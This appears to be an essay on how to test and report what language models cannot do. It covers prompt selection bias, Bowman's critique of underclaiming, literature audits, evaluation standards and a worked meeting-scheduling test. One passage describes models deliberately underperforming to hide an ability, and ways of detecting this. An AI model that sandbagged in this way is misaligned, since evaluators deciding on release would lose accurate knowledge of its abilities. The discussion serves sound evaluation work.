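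This separates lacking the information from being unable to answer, two claims that people often make together. The model seems to have the information for many of these questions, but it is close to true that it can't answer them for a user who can only ask and read the reply. However, 1,000 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 0.3%, which could be far better than guessing the name of a stranger's spouse. The test also used only one wording of each question.

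*Agentic Large Language Models* lists three reasons why a model might seem to know something but not act on it. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unprompted, or its internal information may not be connected to what it does. A better prompt can fix the second problem, as it did for Sonnet 4.5 on the car wash question. The third reason seems more likely for the answers that never appeared in 1,000 tries, and rewording the prompt may not help with those.

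### Prompts that do too much

A tester who tries hard enough to get a right answer from a model may end up supplying it. The French dictionary is an obvious case, but others are less clear. A worked example may contain most of the solution. A list of the steps can help even when the answers given for those steps are wrong, as the tests with pictures and video showed.

One check is to give the same prompt to a model known to be weak. If it does just as well, the prompt probably supplies much of what is needed to solve the task. In the Tower of Hanoi experiment, small models made about as few errors per move as more advanced ones. The prompt contained the strategy and the current position, so each step was evidently easy. The experiment was designed to make the steps easy, but this also means that the million-move solution can't show that the model is good at planning.

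Trying many prompts and reporting the best score can also overstate a model's ability. Suppose a model is only guessing on 100 yes-or-no questions. Any one prompt will score about 50%, give or take five points. If a tester tries 50 prompts and the results are independent, the best will score about 61% on average. By itself, 61% looks like fairly good evidence of an ability, but on 100 new questions the same prompt will score about 50%. The effect is smaller when the prompts are similar, because their scores tend to rise and fall together.

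The remedy is to choose the prompt using one set of questions and measure the result on another. Greenblatt and colleagues did this with their training methods, using 30% of the problems to recover the hidden ability and 20% to measure the result.

Comparing models fairly also requires equal effort on each model. If a company tries 50 prompts on its own model and one on a competitor's, its model will look better even if the two are equally good. Using the same prompt for both isn't always fair either, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit the other. It is fairer to give each model the same number of prompts, tokens and training examples, then test both on new questions.

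The tester should set that budget before seeing any results. Otherwise they can keep trying until the model succeeds or stop after the first bad prompt, depending on which result they expect.

### Claiming that an ability is absent

Some evaluators have to judge what a model can't do. For example, before releasing a model, a company may need to decide whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a company's test result is a lower bound on what the model can do, because other people may find ways to get better performance from it. The paper recommends paying independent testers to look for them.

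Before concluding that a model can't do a task, an evaluator can give it tools, a large reasoning budget and further training on good examples, and show that the same methods recover a deliberately hidden ability in a similar model. If the model still scores no better than guessing, the evaluator has good evidence that someone with similar resources won't easily get it to do the task. For tasks that human experts can't do, though, there may be no good examples to train on, and reinforcement learning may not help because it works only if the model sometimes succeeds.

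Showing that a model can't do something is harder if the model might be underperforming on purpose. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that behaviour alone can't rule this out. If a model can make every distinction that the evaluator can, it can behave exactly like a model without the ability. An evaluator who relies only on behaviour must therefore assume that the model is cooperating. The paper predicts that giving a model more time or tokens won't reveal that it is hiding an ability, but that a more capable evaluator might. It also predicts that adding random noise to the model's parameters should make the hidden ability reappear.

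An evaluator can defend the limited claim that the methods tried, within the budget available, didn't get the model to do better than guessing. If the company then releases the model's weights, other people can keep trying with their own methods and budgets, and the company can't stop them.

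## How failures are reported and how a test should be written up

People who repeat an evaluator's result often leave out the model, methods and budget it applies to. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2022) gives examples of language researchers writing as if the best systems were less capable than they are, which Bowman calls underclaiming. It looks mainly at how papers describe and cite earlier failures.

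### A 2017 result and its later citations

Bowman's first example is *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), which added a distracting sentence to the end of each paragraph in SQuAD, a test with questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. One paragraph was about quarterbacks, including John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. The added sentence gave the jersey number of a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Before the sentence was added, a model correctly answered that Elway was the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. Afterwards, it answered Dean.

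Across 16 models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. (F1 gives partial credit for answers that share words with the right one.) People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5. Both lower scores come from a search in which Jia and Liang tried up to five added sentences for each question and counted the worst result. With one sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2 and the models averaged about 47. The search therefore accounts for about 10 points of the models' 39-point drop and about 10 of the people's 13. The remaining drop was much larger for the models, so the study was good evidence of a weakness in the models of 2017.

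Newer models did better. Bowman compares the strongest of the 2017 models with two later ones that another team tested:

| Model | Year | Original questions | Worst added sentence | Random added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

The weakness remained in 2019, when a random sentence lowered XLNet's score by 12 points, though it had lowered people's scores by only three or four. But the shortfall from a perfect score had roughly halved. Researchers kept citing the 2017 result without saying which models it was about. In 2020 the linguist Tal Linzen used it to support a claim about "current deep learning systems". *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, describes the 16 models as state of the art, although BERT had come out the year before.

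Researchers also cite adversarial test sets without explaining how the questions were chosen. Bowman found a paper that used results from *Adversarial NLI* to argue that language models ignore negation but didn't mention that people had written the questions to make models fail.

New research on limitations often covers old models. Bowman randomly sampled ten language-model analysis papers from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. The choice of model can decide the result. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have studied with much the same methods, got 96%.

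Bowman also points out that developers deliberately reproduce old successes with each new model but have no such reason to reproduce old failures. People can therefore go on citing an outdated failure for a long time.

### Hype or ordinary incentives

Bowman describes underclaiming as an overreaction to hype and warns that it can backfire. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to trust researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias.

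Some readers of a draft accepted Bowman's examples but doubted his explanation that researchers were trying to lower expectations of the technology. They replied that academics understate earlier work even in fields without hype, because a new method looks better when the existing ones look bad. Several of the papers Bowman criticises cite an old failure and then propose a fix for it, which is odd if the aim is to lower expectations. Other cases may be carelessness, such as copying an old description of a result. One reader cited a paper that advertised a new model's 91% on an ethics test against 52% for GPT-3. GPT-3 had received no examples in its prompt, and with a few it scored about 84%. Bowman agreed with much of this, and ordinary incentives do seem to explain the examples better.

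### What reviews of the literature have found

Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, searched nearly 250,000 papers and found 14,648 that discuss the limitations of language models. By early 2025, such papers made up over 30% of all papers on language models.

The largest review of how researchers test models is *Frontier Lag*, which covers 18,574 papers with positive or negative results. It uses an index that combines many benchmarks to measure how far each paper's best model was behind the best one available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, about a third more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers didn't give a test date, so *Frontier Lag* usually assumes that testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers with a known date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.5 points.

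The same audit gives some evidence on motives. If researchers were choosing weak models to get negative results, papers with negative conclusions should have larger gaps than papers with positive ones. The auditors expected this difference but found no sign of it, and outdated models are a problem in both kinds of paper.

Papers often omit basic details of their tests. Of the papers the auditors could read in full, only 18.4% gave a test date, and only 21.2% of those that tested models with a reasoning mode specified whether it was on. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

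Smaller reviews report similar omissions:

- *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* covers 137 studies. About 39% gave the date of the queries, 35% gave the number of queries, and only one study described testing its prompts.
- *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* covers 31 studies, most of which asked each question only once. The reviewers worried that some researchers might be reporting only the best answers.
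- *Chasing Shadows* (2025) covers 72 papers on security. In 47% of them, the reviewers found at least some sign that the authors had applied results from one model to others without enough evidence.

None of these reviews is limited to reported failures, so the share of failure claims that depend on a single run or prompt is still unknown.

An old result can still be a good one. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, found that the newest model named was typically about nine months old when the work appeared. It argues that a 500-day-old study can still be authoritative about the past, while a 20-day-old benchmark can mislead if its conclusion is about "AI" in general. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) does well to limit its conclusion to the models it tested. It covers four OpenAI models tested between March and June 2025 and states that it doesn't claim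 newer models are equally unstable.

### What current standards ask for

In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests of language models, and invited comments until the end of March. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, also from NIST, lists the draft's three parts, which cover choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The draft recommends measuring uncertainty, considering results on individual test items as well as averages, and qualifying any claims.

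The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 treats the number of attempts per item as a choice between cost and precision. Researchers at Princeton University, who had run 14 models five times on each task, objected in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because a single run can't show whether a model always fails the same tasks. They are right about claims of consistency, but an average failure rate can be estimated without repeats.

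NAAIMES, an international network of government evaluators, published *Best Practice* (2026) in July. It tells evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, adjust prompts on one set of items and measure on another, keep full logs, and record which settings they tried and discarded.

Academic checklists overlap with this advice. In software engineering, *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) requires the exact prompts, the date and time, and a confidence interval for each main result. *Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. It also describes a 2025 review in which Bean and colleagues examined 445 benchmarks and made eight recommendations for improving construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

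These standards are mainly for people who run a whole benchmark and offer little help to a reader looking at one published failure. VERSIO-AI adds seven details to older checklists: model snapshot, test date, reasoning mode, tools, supporting software, prompting strategy and sampling settings. None of them covers how many questions the author tried before finding the failure. NAAIMES comes closer with its record of discarded settings, but its guidance excludes both the interpretation of results and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately search for failures.

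Bowman proposes that anyone describing a failure should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. The description should also include the number of tries, which Bowman's rule leaves out.

### A worked test: meetings across time zones

Suppose a firm with offices in London, New York, Bengaluru and Sydney wants to know whether a model can schedule its meetings. The firm and all its results are invented.

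The firm will claim that the model "can't reliably" do the job if it gets more than 5% of staff requests wrong. An answer is right if it gives the earliest time when everyone is free, in each person's local time. The firm writes down both rules and the rest of the plan before running the test.

To cover typical items, the test uses 400 requests drawn at random from the 12,000 that staff sent last year, with their original wording. Of these, 100 are set aside for trying out prompts and the other 300 are used for measurement.

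**Answer keys.** A program works out each answer from a time-zone database, and two employees check it separately. They replace any request that has more than one defensible answer with another chosen at random, and record how many they replaced. One request asks for the earliest one-hour call on Tuesday 17 March 2026 between someone in London and someone in New York, both free from 9:00 to 17:00 local time. The right answer is 13:00 in London, which is 9:00 in New York, because the United States had already moved its clocks forward and Britain hadn't. In most weeks the answer would be 14:00 in London, so a hurried employee could easily put that in the key.

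The firm uses the same model version, instructions and medium reasoning setting throughout, and allows no tools. The model attempts each request five times, each in a new conversation. The firm calculates the failure rate from the first attempts and uses all five to check whether failures recur. It counts refusals and crashes as failures, but also counts them separately.

**A separate adversarial set.** Staff write 60 requests they expect to be hard, involving clock changes, half-hour time differences and meetings that fall on different dates in different offices. They write all 60 before running the model and keep every one, whatever the result. The firm reports this score separately.

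Three office assistants each answer 100 of the 300 requests, also without tools, and get 91% right on average. If they had got only half right, the firm would have checked whether the requests were unclear or the marking too strict. Their score doesn't change the 5% limit.

**Better elicitation.** If the model misses the target, the firm spends up to $500 trying to improve its performance on the 100 requests it set aside. The firm tries worked examples, more reasoning, a tool for running code and up to 20 prompts. It then runs the best combination once on the 300 requests.

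**The log.** The firm saves every attempt with its time, settings and full output, including trial runs and prompts it abandoned.

### Three results and how to describe them

*Model A* gets 294 of the 300 typical requests right on the first attempt, and 33 of the 60 difficult ones. The firm can write:

> In December 2026, model A, with our standard instructions and no tools, got 2% of 300 randomly chosen staff requests wrong (95% interval: 0.9% to 4.3%). It got 45% of 60 deliberately difficult requests wrong.

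So on staff requests, model A fits "can't perfectly" but not "can't reliably", given the firm's limit of 5%. "Model A gets time zones wrong almost half the time" would be an overstatement, because that figure comes from requests that staff wrote to be hard. Combining the two sets would also be misleading, since the overall failure rate would be 9%, which is above the limit only because the firm wrote 60 hard requests instead of, say, ten.

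*Model B* gets 240 of the 300 requests right on the first attempt. It fails 48 of the other 60 on all five attempts, so asking again would rarely help. When it can run code, it gets 297 right.

> Without tools, model B can't reliably schedule our meetings. It got 20% of 300 typical requests wrong (95% interval: 16% to 25%), and our limit is 5%. With a tool for running code, it got 1% wrong.

A headline such as "AI can't schedule meetings across time zones" would apply one model's result to all models, not mention the tool, and present a 20% failure rate as complete inability.

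*Model C* is a small, cheap model that gets only 24 right. The firm compares it with a program that ignores time zones and gets 26 right by luck. After all the attempts to elicit better performance, model C gets 27.

> We found no way to make model C schedule our meetings better than a program that ignores time zones. We spent $500 trying 20 prompts, worked examples, more reasoning and a tool for running code.

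This is good evidence for "can't" within that budget. The claim "Model C doesn't understand time zones" goes too far, because the model may be able to convert a single time correctly and fail only when it has to compare several calendars. The firm could check this by asking for single conversions. The firm also hasn't tried further training.

### Reporting one striking failure

Most people who come across a strange answer won't run 1,500 attempts, but they can still report it fairly in a short paragraph. Suppose a user finds that model A gets the London and New York question wrong:

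> On 2 December 2026, I gave model A (version 1.3, default settings, no tools) this prompt in a new conversation: "Find the earliest one-hour slot on Tuesday 17 March 2026 for a call between London and New York. Both people are free from 9:00 to 17:00 local time." It answered 14:00 in London. The right answer is 13:00, because New York had already changed its clocks. I had tried 22 other scheduling questions first, and it got them all right. I then asked the London and New York question 20 more times in new conversations, and it was wrong 7 times.

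Reporting the 22 earlier questions lets readers know that the user found this failure by searching for one. The rerun rate excludes the original wrong answer because that answer is why the user chose the question. Seven failures in 20 is a rate of 35%, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 57%. That supports "can't reliably" for this one prompt if the limit is 10%, but it is weak evidence of how often model A gets other scheduling questions wrong. A user who didn't count the earlier questions can give a rough number or say they don't know.

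The user could also help explain the failure by asking the same question about 17 February, when New York was the usual five hours behind London. If the model gets that right 20 times out of 20, the clock change probably causes the failure.

The user should also save the full answers, since other people may soon be unable to repeat the test. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) measured eight models through online services, and four of those services were withdrawn within ten weeks. If model A disappears too, a later writer can still cite the result accurately: "In December 2026, model A version 1.3 got this question wrong in 7 of 20 reruns."
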